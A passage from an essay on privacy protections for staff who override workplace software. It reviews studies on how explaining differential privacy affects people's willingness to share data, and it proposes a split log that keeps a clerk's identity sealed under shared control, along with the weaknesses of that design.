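A newer Google system, described in *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), tries to recover some of the rare cases. Privacy thresholds can miss uncommon categories, so the system uses a language model to suggest plausible ones that the data alone didn't reveal. It then publishes an artificial table with statistics similar to those of the real one. A hospital could use such a table to see which kinds of patient are associated with which kinds of dosing error. But the model can't suggest every possible fault, and a nurse's report is most valuable when it describes one that nobody else has thought of.

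### Does explaining the protection make people more willing to share?

A protection that staff don't believe in won't make them object more often. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking people whether they would share their salary or medical records, which is only loosely similar to contradicting their employer's software.

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, surveyed 2,424 people across two surveys. In the first, they asked people which leaks worried them and then told them how likely those leaks were. Some read that there was no risk, and others that the risk was greater than that of someone breaking into their bank account. Among people who worried about hackers, the odds of agreeing to share data were about three times as high in the first group as in the second. The odds were roughly twice as high among people who worried about the police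 or about other organisations getting the data.

In the second survey, Cummings and colleagues told people that differential privacy would protect their data, using one of six typical descriptions. This didn't make them more willing to share, probably because someone worried about the police can't tell from a phrase such as "injects statistical noise" whether the police can see their records.

An earlier study by Xiong and colleagues found that people were more willing to share data when they were promised differential privacy. The study excluded participants who still misunderstood the explanation after reading it twice, so it shows what might happen if an employer trained its staff properly. *Don't Look at the Data!* (2023) describes another study, which found that explanations had little effect because people had made up their minds before they heard about the protection.

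Smart and colleagues tested different explanations of a privacy method on 698 people. A label listing who could and couldn't see the data gave people more accurate expectations than a description of how the method worked. Adding a short description of the method to the label increased trust. An employer should therefore start with "your manager can't see your name" and then briefly explain the method.

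But better wording won't give staff any control. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) observes that the people whose data go into such systems usually have the least say over them. Staff might trust a log more if they chose who held the key.

### A split log

An employer could combine the simpler protections by splitting each refusal into two records. The engineers' record would hold the software version, the rounded time, the output, what the clerk did instead and the problem she reported. The sealed record would hold her name and any private note. Only a random entry number would connect the two, and opening the sealed record would require both a safety investigator and someone the staff had chosen.

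Those with access to the sealed record could open it only after serious harm, on strong evidence of sabotage, or at the clerk's request, and they would have to tell her when they did. The employer would delete the sealed record after a fixed period, such as a year, unless an investigation was under way. It would also agree in writing never to use either record in appraisals, pay or discipline over ordinary disagreements with the software. The same rules would have to cover records of acceptance, as in the proposed Right to Override Act.

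Following Smart and colleagues' findings, the notice to staff could be a label:

| Who might want to know | Can they see that you overrode the system? |
|---|---|
| Your manager | Not from the log |
| The engineers | They see the override but not your name |
| A safety investigator | Yes, after serious harm, if your representative agrees that the rules allow it |
| A court | Yes, if it orders us to open the record |
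| A hacker | Only by breaking into both records, or by recognising the case |

If the engineers had a question for the clerk, the staff's representative could pass it on. If 40 complaints arrived in a day, the representative could tell the engineers whether they came from one person or many, without naming anyone.

Anthropic already separates two uses of Clio in a similar way. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that research results are always aggregated, but that a small number of authorised staff can link the results of safety investigations to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that the safety version helped uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam, which would have been hard to ban without knowing which accounts they were. But Anthropic holds both versions and alone decides when to use the one with identities,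 whereas in the split log the employer couldn't open the seal alone.

Managers could still identify clerks who make bad decisions by having someone review a random sample of each clerk's finished cases without seeing what the software had recommended. Careless clerks would do badly in this review whether they had followed the software or overridden it, while careful clerks could override it often without being penalized.

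The design still has serious weaknesses. The repairs system may record who last edited each request, which would let a manager identify the clerk without the split log. On a desk of 12, the manager may recognise the case or have heard the clerk complain about it. "Serious harm" is vague, and an employer under pressure will be tempted to stretch it. The staff's representative can refuse, but may not want to be the person who obstructed an inquiry into a child's death.

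The ban on using overrides in appraisals would be hard to enforce. A manager who resents a clerk's overrides can mark her down for something else, and she would struggle to prove the real reason, as the case of Amber Lynch's late paperwork at naviHealth shows. A very small employer has no separate person to hold the key. It could pay an outside firm to hold it, but in an office of three people everyone will still know who changed the ranking.
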